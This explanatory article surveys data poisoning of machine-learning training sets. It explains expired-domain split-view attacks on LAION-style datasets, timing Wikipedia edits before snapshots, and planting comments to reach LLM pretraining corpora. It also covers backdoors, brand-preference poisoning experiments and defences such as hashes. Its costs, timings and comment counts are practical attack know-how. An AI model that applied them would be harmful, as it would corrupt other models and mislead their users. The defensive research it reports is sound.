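# Data poisoning through training data collection, including clean-label attacks on imbalanced datasets

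## How training data is gathered and where an attacker can enter

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that a machine-learning model learns to misbehave as an attacker wants. The model learns its behaviour from examples, so anyone who supplies them has some influence over the result. Researchers call a planted or altered example a poison.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the earliest poisoning attack in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning to 2006. It targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms. Work on spam filters followed in 2008, using spam emails padded with long runs of words from ordinary mail. A filter trained on them began to block legitimate messages. In hundreds of later papers, researchers assumed that an attacker could get examples into the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini,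 Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether this was true. By then, datasets had grown from thousands of hand-picked examples to billions of items from the web, too many to check individually.

### An image and a web page on their way to a model

A website's owner chooses its pictures and usually their alt-text, a short description in the page's code for cases where a picture cannot be displayed. Common Crawl, an organisation that has archived the web since 2008, visits web pages and stores their code. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how the LAION group used these files to build what was then the largest public collection of captioned images. The group searched the files for image tags with alt-text, downloaded the pictures, and discarded tiny files and captions of fewer than five characters.

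LAION then checked the captions automatically with CLIP, a model from OpenAI. CLIP turns a picture and a text into two vectors, and the cosine of the angle between them measures how well the two match. LAION dropped every English pair that scored below 0.28 and every other pair below 0.26. About 90% of the original 50 billion pairs failed, which left 5.85 billion. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) describes the same kind of filter used for DataComp, another large image collection. No person needs to look at the fox picture at any point, and the hobbyist's alt-text serves as its label.

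LAION released the web addresses of images, with captions and some measurements, and left each developer to download the images later, often with a third party's tool. The developer then receives whatever the current owner of the address chooses to serve. Split-view poisoning exploits this gap between indexing and download. In 2024, after the discovery of links to suspected child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, LAION replaced the dataset with Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of about 5.5 billion pairs, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence* (2025).

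Captions are only one source of labels. For a classifier with a fixed list of classes, the developer may pay annotators to choose one for each picture. In malware detection, software often assigns the labels. Anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, where antivirus software uses signatures to label it as malicious or benign.

Now suppose the hobbyist also writes an article about foxes. The owner controls the page, but visitors may be able to add comments, and on a site such as Wikipedia they can edit the text itself. The owner can also ask crawlers not to collect the page. If the page is open to crawlers, it may be included in a snapshot of the web. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes one that holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, gathered between 7 and 20 August. A snapshot stores the page's content as well as its address,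 so later changes to the live page don't affect it. An attacker's text must therefore be on the page when the crawler copies it. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits the page just before a predictable snapshot.

The language-model developer controls the next step, curation, which turns raw pages into a training corpus through extraction, deduplication and filtering. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a pipeline that began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots. Rules about blocked addresses, length, symbols, repetition, spam phrases and language cut these to 38.8 billion, and deduplication left 9.7 billion. The developers then sorted the remaining documents into bins by 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, and drew the 3.15 billion web documents in the final mixture from these bins.

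Only about one document in eighty was kept, but a new and well-written English text should have better odds. Rules about language, length, spam and similar traits removed some 214 billion documents, which was most of the loss. Deduplication then removed three quarters of what was left. It keeps one copy of each text, so an attacker gains little by posting the same page repeatedly. The other filters mostly check form, meaning whether a text is in English, has a sensible length, and resembles writing that the developers consider good. A false but well-written paragraph can meet all of these conditions.

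*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes who controls whether text on a web page reaches the training data. Site owners decide whether outsiders can add text, crawl providers and developers decide what the crawler captures, and developers decide what to keep. The attacker has little or no direct control over these decisions, and so can't be sure that planted text will reach the training data.

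### Who supplies the data

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) has been the European Union's standard form for describing the training data sources of general-purpose AI models since July 2025. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists the categories as public datasets, private datasets, data scraped from online sources, user data and synthetic data. For studying poisoning, it is more useful to sort sources by who could plant an example, which gives three suppliers.

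The open web is the largest source of training data. In *Olmo 3*, Common Crawl pages made up 76% of the pretraining tokens, the word fragments developers use to measure text. OpenAI also lists Common Crawl text in its published summary for GPT-6 Astra. People who write on the open web have no contract with the developer, and most never learn that their words were used.

Paid or volunteer third parties who supply training data include data vendors, annotators and contributors to public datasets. They also include the people who write example answers for instruction tuning, which teaches a language model to follow requests, and the people who rate the model's answers in reinforcement learning from human feedback. NIST notes that developers may deliberately recruit many participants for both stages. A developer can at least ask a vendor where its data came from, but a single dishonest participant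 among thousands is harder to find.

Users supply data by using the product, through their conversations, ratings or the emails they mark as spam. Some systems also retrain on their own operating data. For example, some detectors of attacks on industrial plants do this because normal readings drift over time. An attacker who feeds false sensor readings into this data can teach the detector to treat a later attack as normal.

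When a model generates synthetic data by rewriting scraped pages, the people who wrote those pages still supply the raw material, so synthetic data need not add a fourth supplier.

### Four questions about an attacker

Security researchers use a threat model to state what they assume an attacker can do. Results on poisoning are hard to interpret without one, and four questions cover most of the differences between cases.

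What an attacker can change depends on where they enter the collection process. Someone who controls an image's web address can replace the image. In the setting Carlini and colleagues studied, such an attacker could not edit the image's caption or add addresses to the dataset's list. A commenter can add text to a web page but can't change the rest of it. A data vendor may control every example in a delivery. None of these people can change the training code or the finished model.

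Researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the training data and the model. The attacker has full knowledge in a white-box attack, almost none in a black-box attack, and something in between in a grey-box attack. The commenter in the work of Graf and colleagues does not know which pages a developer will use, but can run publicly released filtering tools. White-box assumptions are often unrealistic but useful, since a defence that holds against a fully informed attacker should hold against a weaker one. The black-box label can be misleading. *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (Qiu, 2022) found no attack in the survey that worked only in a black-box setting. Most of the black-box scenarios relied on a surrogate, a model that the attacker trains to imitate the real one.

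Whether an attacker controls the labels determines whether checking them could reveal the poisoned examples. The next part discusses this question.

*What do they want?* Some attackers want one wrong answer. They pick a single test image, the attacked image, and try to make the model misclassify it while everything else works as before. The class that an input truly belongs to is the source class, and the class that the attacker wants the model to output is the target class. (Papers in the field sometimes use "target" for the attacked image instead.)

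Other attackers want a backdoor, which is learned misbehaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a face-recognition system that identifies anyone in black-framed glasses as an administrator. The attacker must manipulate both the training data and the input that the finished model receives. Ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor, because the model remains accurate on test images without the trigger. Researchers therefore also report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of inputs with the trigger, on which the model does what the attacker wants.

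An attacker may want a language model to favour a certain claim, story or product when users ask about it, which doesn't require a trigger. Some attackers want the model to work badly for everyone. According to NIST, this kind of attack is usually the easiest to notice because standard measures of performance fall sharply.

### Wrong labels and right ones

Suppose a developer is training a classifier to tell foxes from cats, and an attacker wants it to classify one particular photograph of a fox as "cat". In a dirty-label attack, the attacker submits several similar photographs of that fox labeled "cat", and the model learns the wrong association directly. This method is simple and effective, but anyone who looks at the pictures will see that foxes are labeled as cats.

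In a clean-label attack, every poisoned example carries the label that an honest annotator would give it. For example, the attacker submits photographs of cats with the label "cat", after changing their pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The changes are calculated to make the network process these cats much as it processes the fox that the attacker wants it to classify as a cat. A reviewer who compares each picture with its label finds no error, so more reviewers or better-trained ones would not help.

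Clean-label attacks usually need more poisoned samples than attacks with wrong labels. NIST notes this for backdoors, but adds that clean-label attacks rest on a more realistic assumption.

Definitions of "clean-label" vary slightly. NIST applies the term when the attacker does not control the labels, even if the labels end up wrong. For example, whoever owns the web address of an image in LAION-5B cannot change its caption, "cat", but can replace the picture with one of a fox, leaving the pair mislabelled. LAION's CLIP filter would not catch the swap, because it ran on the original picture. If nobody inspects a collection, an attacker may not need to disguise the poisoned data.

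### Feature space and fine-tuning

How can a cat resemble a fox to a network and not to a person? An image classifier's earlier layers turn an input x into a list of numbers, the feature vector φ(x). The final layer then gives each class k a score:

s_k(x) = w_k · φ(x) + b_k

Here w_k and b_k are values that the network learned in training, and the model outputs the class with the highest score. Feature space is the space of the vectors φ(x), computed just before that final layer. It follows from the formula that the scores of two inputs x and x′ for class k differ by at most

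‖w_k‖ × ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖

If two pictures lie close together in feature space, the model gives them nearly the same scores, however different they look. In a feature-collision attack, the altered cat pictures lie close to the fox picture in this space, and training on them makes the model classify the fox as a cat.

The attacker has to know, or guess, what φ will be. When a developer trains a network from scratch, it starts with random values and all its layers change throughout training, so φ keeps changing too. Fine-tuning instead starts from a pretrained model, which already has useful features, and continues training on a smaller dataset for the new task. Sometimes the developer keeps the earlier layers fixed and trains only the last one. If the pretrained model is also public, an attacker can then compute the exact feature vector of any picture in advance. Qiu observes that feature collision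 works less well on deep networks in which several layers remain trainable. An attack that succeeds every time on a fixed feature extractor may therefore fail against a model trained from scratch, so success rates should be reported together with the kind of training used.

Gao and colleagues note that fine-tuning is common because data and expert labels are expensive. Small datasets leave fewer clean examples to offset the poisoned ones. For language models, the larger pretraining corpora are the hardest to vet, and undoing poisoning at that stage may require retraining the model from scratch.

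### Class imbalance and the choice of denominator

Real datasets rarely have equal numbers of examples in each class, and this unevenness is called class imbalance. A wildlife camera takes thousands of pictures of deer but only a few of lynx, and a hospital has far more scans of common conditions than of rare ones. The usual measure is the imbalance ratio, which is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. For example, 5,000 deer pictures and 100 lynx pictures give a ratio of 50. A class with far fewer examples than the largest is called a minority class.

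Overall accuracy is a poor measure of performance on a rare class. If a test set has 50,000 images and 100 of them are lynx, a model that gets every lynx wrong and everything else right still scores 99.8%.

Imbalance also changes what a poisoning rate means. The rate is the number of poisons as a share of the training data, and the same 25 poisons give very different figures:

| 25 poisons as a share of | Poisoning rate |
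|---|---|
| a whole dataset of 50,000 images | 0.05% |
| one class of 5,000 images | 0.5% |
| one class of 100 images | 25% |

Honest examples outnumber the poisons by 199 to 1 in the class of 5,000 but only 3 to 1 in the class of 100, and a paper that reports a poisoning rate of "0.05%" could be describing either. The poisoned share of a class also depends on whether the attacker altered existing images or added new ones, because 25 poisons added to 100 honest images make up 20% of the enlarged class, not 25%.

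For text, the poisoning rate also depends on whether one counts documents or tokens. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks account for about 0.11% of the documents in the final *Olmo 3* mixture but only 0.04% of the tokens. In the larger pool from which the developers drew that mixture, they account for 0.07% of the documents. If an attacker somehow controlled all of that text, any of these three figures could be reported as the poisoning rate.

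## Expired web domains and Wikipedia snapshots

A person who puts a harmful picture or text online usually cannot know whether any developer will collect it. In a study released in 2023 and published at a security conference in 2024, Carlini and colleagues were the first to show how an outsider could be sure of getting poisoned data into large public datasets. They started from web addresses and articles that dataset makers had already chosen. They described two methods, split-view poisoning and frontrunning poisoning. An attacker chooses between them based on how a dataset reaches its users.

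The researchers call a list of web addresses such as LAION-5B a distributed dataset. Its makers do not have to store the items, which would take several hundred terabytes for LAION-5B, or hand out copyrighted and private pictures. A centralised dataset, such as a Common Crawl or Wikipedia snapshot, is one that everyone receives in the same form.

The attacker in the study has little money, no special skill and no contacts inside the organisations involved. Split-view poisoning works because people who download a distributed dataset rarely check that their files match the ones its makers saw. Frontrunning poisoning works because a site's moderators need time to notice a bad edit.

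### Buying an expired domain

The holder of a domain name rents it and must keep renewing the lease. If the hobbyist who posted the fox picture stops paying, anyone can rent the name and put a different picture at the old address. LAION's list still pairs that address with the hobbyist's caption, so everyone who downloads the dataset from then on receives the new picture with the old caption. The attacker does not need to know when the downloads will happen. Criminals already buy lapsed domains for other purposes, such as spreading malware or taking over email addresses tied to the name.

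To measure how much of a dataset an attacker could take over, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten image datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if none of the four lookups found a record of it, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. They left out domains that resellers held, because buying those is often slow and expensive. The table gives the results for six datasets as shares of each dataset's images.

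| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17% |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

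PubFig and VGG Face contain faces of well-known people, and the other four pair web images with captions. Older lists tend to include more expired domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. The researchers tested COYO-700M on the day of its release and found that an attacker could already control 0.1% of its images for $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, and some domains had lapsed in the meantime. At 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year.

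An old list is only useful to an attacker if people still download the images. To measure this, the researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset, the three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random, and logged the incoming requests. They replied with an error message that download tools skip. About 15 million requests arrived each month, many from search engines and other crawlers. To separate these from real downloads, the researchers counted an IP address only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains, including at least one from each domain, and if at least half of its requests to those domains were for that dataset. For CC3M, this reduced the count from 2,401 IP addresses a month to 64.

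By this count, an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. The researchers give the log's length as twelve months in one place and six in another. The true number of downloads is probably higher, because the count excludes anyone who spread a download over several IP addresses. It also excludes people who fetched only part of a dataset, which is common with the billion-image lists.

To check whether anyone had already carried out this attack, Carlini and colleagues searched for domains that had changed hands and whose images had also changed. Among the CC3M domains with more than ten images, they found one, which belonged to a reseller and returned an advertisement in place of every image. In LAION-400M, 183 million images no longer exactly matched the originals by August 2022, so a changed image is a poor sign of an attack. The researchers examined a few thousand of the affected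 domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and none looked malicious. This is evidence against large attacks on those two datasets up to 2022, but the sample could have missed an attacker who bought a few small domains.

### Swapping 1,000 pictures

Earlier poisoning attacks on models that learn from captioned images used datasets of 3 million images and let the attacker write the captions. LAION-400M is more than a hundred times larger than those datasets, and someone who buys an expired domain can replace the images but not the captions. Carlini and colleagues tested whether replacing images alone would work. They used a private copy of LAION-400M, so the poisoned images reached nobody else.

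The researchers first tested whether they could make a model mislabel a picture. For the label "apple", they chose 1,000 picture-caption pairs whose captions contained the word and whose domains were for sale. They replaced every picture with the same unrelated one. A CLIP model learns to place a picture's vector close to the vector of its caption, so training on these pairs should move the unrelated picture's vector close to that of "apple". To classify a picture, the model compares its vector with those of 1,000 class names and picks the nearest. The researchers repeated the procedure for ten labels, using a different unrelated picture for each, and kept the total cost of the domains below $1,000.

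After training on the altered dataset, the model gave the attacker's label to 60% of the attacked images. The second test targeted the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The filter blocks a picture if its CLIP vector is too close to those of certain sexual or otherwise unsuitable concepts. The researchers paired harmless pictures with captions that LAION had marked as unsafe. The filter then blocked at least 90% of the ten harmless pictures.

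A thousand pictures are 0.00025% of LAION-400M, but to save money the researchers ran all twenty attacks in a single training run, so the dataset contained up to 20,000 poisons, or about 0.005%. The success rates are rough because they come from one model and ten attacked images per test. Still, several successes out of ten are enough to establish that the attacker does not need to control the captions. The researchers did not try to hide the poisons. A person would immediately notice the same unrelated picture under 1,000 captions about apples, but nobody looks through all 400 million pairs.

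### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

An attacker can edit Wikipedia without buying its domain. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, and about half of the edits they revert last less than five minutes. A malicious edit made at a random time would therefore rarely reach a training set.

Developers train on downloadable snapshots of Wikipedia, called dumps, because Wikipedia forbids them to crawl the live site. If a bad edit is on a page when the snapshot is taken, it stays in that snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer removes it from the site a minute later.

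In 2022, copying of the English Wikipedia began on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs worked through the articles in order of their identification numbers, at much the same pace each time. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, published live progress reports and the time of every edit. From this information, Carlini and colleagues could predict when most articles would be copied to within about half an hour. In an attack called frontrunning poisoning, an attacker edits an article shortly before it is copied, which leaves volunteers too little time to undo the edit.

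The researchers considered it unethical to measure the success rate by vandalising articles, so they estimated it from existing records. They collected 18 months of edits to the English Wikipedia, up to June 2022, and identified reversions by words in editors' comments, such as "rv" for "revert". They assumed that each reversion undid the edit just before it. About 32% of the reversions came more than an hour after that edit.

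An edit can fail in two ways. If the attacker makes it too early, a volunteer may revert it before the copy, and if the attacker makes it too late, the program has already copied the article. The expected share of successful edits is therefore the average, over all articles, of

(1 − probability of a reversion before the copy) × (1 if the edit precedes the copy, otherwise 0)

With the best timing, an attacker who tried once on every English Wikipedia article would have an average success rate of 6.5%. This does not mean the attacker could rewrite 6.5% of the encyclopedia, since Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks vandals. For a single article, the estimate is cautious in some respects, because the researchers counted doubtful timings as failures and did not let the attacker try again after a reversion. However, they chose the best timing with hindsight, which may make the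 estimate too high.

They repeated the analysis for 35 other languages. The results ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 Wikipedias were easier to poison than the English one. Small Wikipedias take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, so the copying times are easier to predict. Multilingual models also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia. The multilingual version of BERT, an early language model from Google, was trained only on Wikipedia. The figures for these languages are less certain than the English one because nobody on the team was an active editor in any of them and the lists of reversion words were incomplete.

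The 6.5% figure is now commonly cited to argue that poisoning pretraining data is feasible, and *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) relies on it. But it only measures entry into the snapshot. Graf and colleagues point out in their work on web comments that the study behind the figure did not follow the poisons through text extraction and quality filtering. Those steps could still remove an edit captured in the snapshot.

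### Checking downloads against a hash

A cryptographic hash function turns a file into a short string of characters, called a hash, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash. To prevent split-view poisoning, the makers of a distributed dataset can publish the hash of each original image next to its web address. The download tool then computes the hash of each file it receives and discards the file if its hash differs from the published one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different picture with the same hash under a modern function such as SHA-256, so the buyer of an expired domain can no longer substitute one. This defense works only if the makers compute the hashes before the attacker takes over the address and users can trust the list of addresses and hashes.

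Hash checks also reject images that have changed for innocent reasons, such as when site owners resize or crop them, save them in other formats or upload sharper versions. Carlini and colleagues had the original CC3M files from 2018 and downloaded the images again from the same addresses in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of these matched their original hashes. A developer who enforced the check would therefore lose 1.8 million images that were still online and keep a third of the original dataset.

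A perceptual hash stays nearly the same when a picture's file changes but the picture still looks the same. COYO-700M came with perceptual hashes. Checking them discards fewer harmless pictures than checking exact hashes, but a determined attacker can still adjust a harmful picture until its perceptual hash matches that of the original.

Some reviewers of the 2024 publication were unimpressed by the attack because it works only where standard integrity checks are missing. The researchers replied that these checks were missing from every large dataset of the previous decade. Even where hashes existed, people seldom used them. PubFig and FaceScrub, another collection of faces, both had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them.

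After the researchers contacted the makers of all ten datasets, six datasets, including CC3M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B, soon had published image hashes. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the tool behind about three quarters of the requests to their domains. *DataComp* (2023) included a SHA-256 hash for every image as a "safeguard for data poisoning". But three other large datasets were released without hashes after the study first appeared, and an optional check protects only the people who turn it on. LAION-400M's makers kept the check optional because, in the researchers' words, many people "prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one".

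LAION (2024) explains that it computed the hashes for LAION-5B in early 2023 because of the poisoning study. The hashes also helped when LAION later had to remove links to suspected child sexual abuse material. It compared its records with more than 16 million hashes from child-protection organisations, found 2,236 matching links and deleted them without opening any.

Datasets are still commonly distributed as lists of web addresses. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, counted 2.2 million downloads of the DataComp datasets, whose users must fetch every image from the web themselves. Video datasets now use this format too. In 2026 LAION released a dataset built on 1.3 billion video addresses from Common Crawl, and LAION's *Dataset Versions* lists several editions that contain addresses and descriptive data but no video files.

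Storing the images centrally avoids the problem. *Public Domain 12M* (2024), a collection of 12 million images, stores its own copies, partly because other people can change what an open-web link leads to. This is possible because the images are in the public domain, whereas copyright rules it out for most images on the web.

### Randomising or delaying snapshots

Hashes do not help against frontrunning, because the malicious edit is already in the official snapshot that everyone downloads. Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to how Wikimedia makes its snapshots.

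One is to copy the articles in random order. The attacker then can't tell when an article's turn will come, and has to keep the bad edit on the page for the whole time that copying takes. If moderators need a time Δ to remove an edit and copying takes a time T, the share of articles safe from a single edit is about

1 − Δ/T

Reverted edits on the English Wikipedia lasted an average of 2.5 hours, much longer than the typical five minutes, because some bad edits survive for days. Copying articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 90% of them. This estimate assumes that the attacker does not restore the edit from another account after a moderator removes it.

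The other proposal is to delay publication. Wikimedia would copy an article, wait, apply any corrections that trusted moderators made in the meantime, and then release the snapshot. According to the records, moderators made about 50% of their reversions within five minutes and 90% within a day. A one-day wait would therefore reduce the share of bad edits that remain in the snapshot from 50% to 10%.

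These percentages come only from edits that somebody eventually reverted. A false statement that nobody noticed does not appear in the records, and neither random order nor a delay would remove it. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could choose quiet articles or languages with few moderators, or make changes that look valid to a human reader. *Small edits, large models* (2026) shows that edits can affect a model without looking like vandalism. It traces how a group of volunteers who improve Wikipedia's coverage of animal welfare influenced language models. Their edits were factual, followed Wikipedia's rules and survived normal review, so moderators had no reason to revert them and a waiting period would have let them all through.

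Wikimedia acknowledged the vulnerability before the study came out, and it has since changed its procedures, though apparently for other reasons. In January 2026, the foundation decided to drop the mid-month run and publish snapshots once a month (Wikimedia, 2026). It also introduced new exports to replace most of the old text dumps. Wikimedia's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* describes how these exports draw on a stored table of page histories and states that the aim is more reliable service. Neither document mentions random order or a waiting period.

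An attacker now has half as many snapshots a year to target, but the schedule is still public. The old system also still produces one widely used file, which contains the current text of all articles. By August 2026 Wikimedia was recommending the new exports on its download page. These include earlier versions of each page, so developers could add their own delay, for example by taking the version of each article from a week before the export and skipping any edit that a moderator had since reverted.

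Most of the web has no such record. Common Crawl has no moderators who revert bad changes and no trusted original to compare a page with, and a legitimate update can alter a page completely. Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could accept a picture's caption only if the two appear together on many websites, which would force an attacker to control many sites at once. They left the details to future work, because the right rule depends on how each developer processes and combines the pages.

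## Comments on web pages that reach a language model's corpus

Many blogs and news sites let visitors comment on articles, and a crawler that copies the page usually copies the comments too. In July 2026, Graf and colleagues estimated how often an attacker's comment would end up in a language model's pretraining corpus. Unlike someone who edits Wikipedia just before a snapshot, this attacker can't predict which pages will be used, and so has to comment on many of them.

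### Three probabilities

Graf and colleagues call their method HALFLIFE. It follows a comment through three steps and multiplies the chances of getting through each one:

P(inclusion) = P(page accepts the comment) × P(extractor keeps the comment) × P(filters keep the page)

For the first step, they searched 100 archive files from a Common Crawl snapshot of late 2025 and found comment sections on 372,883 pages. Most of these require an account, but visitors could post without one on 84,429 pages, or 3.4% of all pages searched.

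The second step turns the page's code into plain text. Resiliparse's *HTML2Text*, the extractor in this pipeline, can apply simple rules that remove navigation menus, sidebars, footers and some advertisements. It kept 71.9% of comments. In the third step, the filters that Olmo 3's developers published kept 5.5% of the pages. The result is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%, which is one crawled page in 740.

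This figure describes a page picked at random from the crawl. An attacker can see which pages have an open comment form and skip the rest, so the chance that a comment that appears on a page reaches the corpus is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%. According to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor. To get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus, an attacker would need about 6,300 comments on pages that the crawler later copies, and would have to search about 186,000 random pages to find that many open forms. A program could easily do this, though a comment in the middle of someone else's article may have less effect than a document written for the attack.

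At the other extreme, an attacker could comment on every open page. In a snapshot of 2.14 billion pages, the size of Common Crawl's August 2026 release, this would take 73 million comments, of which about 2.9 million would reach the corpus.

### How the filters arrive at 5.5%

As in *Olmo 3*, the pipeline filters pages by form, language and quality, and drops any page whose quality score falls below a cutoff. The language filter alone removes most pages. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, found that only 28.1% of a sample of raw Common Crawl pages from 2026 were in English. If pages with comment forms have a similar mix of languages, about one in five English pages passes the other filters, so an attacker who targets only English sites has much better odds than 5.5%.

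The real *Olmo 3* corpus gives a similar figure. Its rules on form and language kept 15.4% of documents, and the final selection by topic and quality kept about 32% of the documents left after deduplication. Multiplying the two gives 5.0%.

All these filters score whole documents. A short comment hardly changes the score of a long article, so whether it gets through depends mostly on the rest of the page. In one of the simulations, a page with a comment that gravity does not exist in Australia passed with a quality score about 300 times the cutoff.

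Graf and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could get more comments to survive by rewriting them. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, rewrote comments over several rounds, with feedback on which earlier versions had survived. The survival rate did not rise significantly, as one would expect if survival depends mostly on the host page.

The filters aren't designed to detect poisoned text. Zhang and colleagues took the poisoned examples from three published attacks, paired each with its clean original, and ran both through similar filters. The survival rates of the poisoned and clean versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some tests more of the poisoned versions survived.

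### Why advertisements fail

Graf and colleagues found that advertisements can't be used to get text into the corpus, because their text never gets into the page's own code. Advertising would otherwise seem easier than commenting, since anyone can buy space on thousands of websites at once and the site owners don't approve each advertisement.

A crawler like Common Crawl's downloads a page without running the scripts that fetch its advertisements. Of 1.06 million advertising slots in the crawled pages, 92.9% were empty placeholders. Almost all the others were fragments that the researchers could not classify, and 0.15% were image banners. The researchers found no text advertisements.

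Some crawlers do run the programs, as a browser would, so the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages again this way. Most slots now filled, but 75.9% of the slots held a frame from another website, and browsers do not let the surrounding page read the contents of such a frame. Another 5.6% held readable text, but advertisers wrote none of it. Two thirds of that text was Google's list of suggested topics, which appears when nobody has bought the slot, and the rest was stray program code.

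These results apply to advertisements that networks place automatically. Sponsored articles and affiliate links are part of the page itself, but they are hard to place on a large scale because the site owner chooses them.

### Rewriting the corpus with a model

Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training. To test how this affects poison, Graf and colleagues took four kinds from *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* and inserted each into about 300 pages that had already passed the filters. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, then paraphrased each page in the style of Wikipedia, one paragraph at a time.

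| Poison | What had to survive | Pages where it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repeating the user's instructions after a trigger | the word-for-word repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | the trigger | 6.7% |
| A claim that one product or company is better than another | the claim | 65.3% |

Paraphrasing destroys anything that depends on exact characters, including the backdoor's trigger. The harmful answers survived on 70.0% of the pages, but they do not form a backdoor without the trigger. A good paraphrase should preserve claims made in ordinary language, and about two thirds of them survived.

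Newer systems rewrite more selectively. In *ReScraper* (2026), a model decides whether to keep, edit, rewrite or delete each page. It never paraphrases the pages it keeps, so odd strings on those pages stay unless a cleaning rule removes them. It also rewrites some pages that ordinary rules would have deleted, including forum answers, so a planted claim on such a page could reach the corpus.

### Training on planted brand preferences

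Because claims survive best, Graf and colleagues used them to test whether planted comments change a model. They chose three pairs of rivals: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 20 short exchanges that favoured one side. They then trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training). Poisons made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens.

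The researchers measured how often each model chose the favoured name and compared this with a clean model of the same size. Clean models chose the favoured name between 51% and 57% of the time. The table gives the shift in percentage points, first for the base model, which has only been through pretraining, and then after instruction tuning.

| Parameters | Base, 0.001% | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | Tuned, 0.001% | Tuned, 0.01% | Tuned, 0.1% |
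|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

The base models learned the preference. At the lowest rate, one token in 100,000, the larger models shifted more than the small ones. Instruction tuning then removed most of the effect, reducing the shift from 19.0 points to 2.6 in the largest model at the 0.1% rate.

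Those 2.6 points may well be meaningless. In both of the largest models, a rate of 0.1% left a smaller shift after tuning than 0.01% did, which suggests that differences of a point or two are noise. The wording of the poison also matters. The results in the table come from exchanges with "User" and "Assistant" labels, which a developer could easily filter out. Without labels, the poison looks more like a real comment, and it moved the largest base model by 18.2 points, though the shift after tuning was −0.3.

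This is partly reassuring for someone who uses a finished chatbot. But the largest model in the experiment is small by current standards, and the test covered mild preferences between well-known brands, which the rest of the corpus discusses often. The corpus would contain less competing text about an obscure person or product. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* had also reported that the effects of poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data can outlast later training. The two studies used different models and tuning procedures, so it is unclear how large the lasting effect is. Developers who build on a published base model start with one that still has the full shift.

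The experiment also did not test whether comments could reach these rates. If a comment makes up a twentieth of the text on its page, and filters remove pages with comment forms at the same rate as other pages, then commenting on every open page in a crawl would poison 2.4% of the surviving documents and about 0.12% of the tokens. Reaching the 0.1% rate would therefore require comments on about four fifths of all open pages. Reaching the 0.001% rate would require about 600,000 comments for a single snapshot of 2.14 billion pages, and more for a corpus that draws on many snapshots.

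### How far to trust the 0.13%

Graf and colleagues posted test comments only on their own copies of WordPress, the software behind 85.2% of the pages with comments, because posting on real websites could have harmed the sites and their users. They kept the default settings and allowed anonymous comments. The comments appeared on the pages and came through text extraction intact.

Sites often have defences that a saved copy of the page does not show, such as a spam filter or a rule that the owner must approve comments. The 3.4% figure is therefore probably too high for an attacker who posts without an account. It may be too low for an attacker who is willing to create accounts, because more than four times as many pages have a comment section of some kind.

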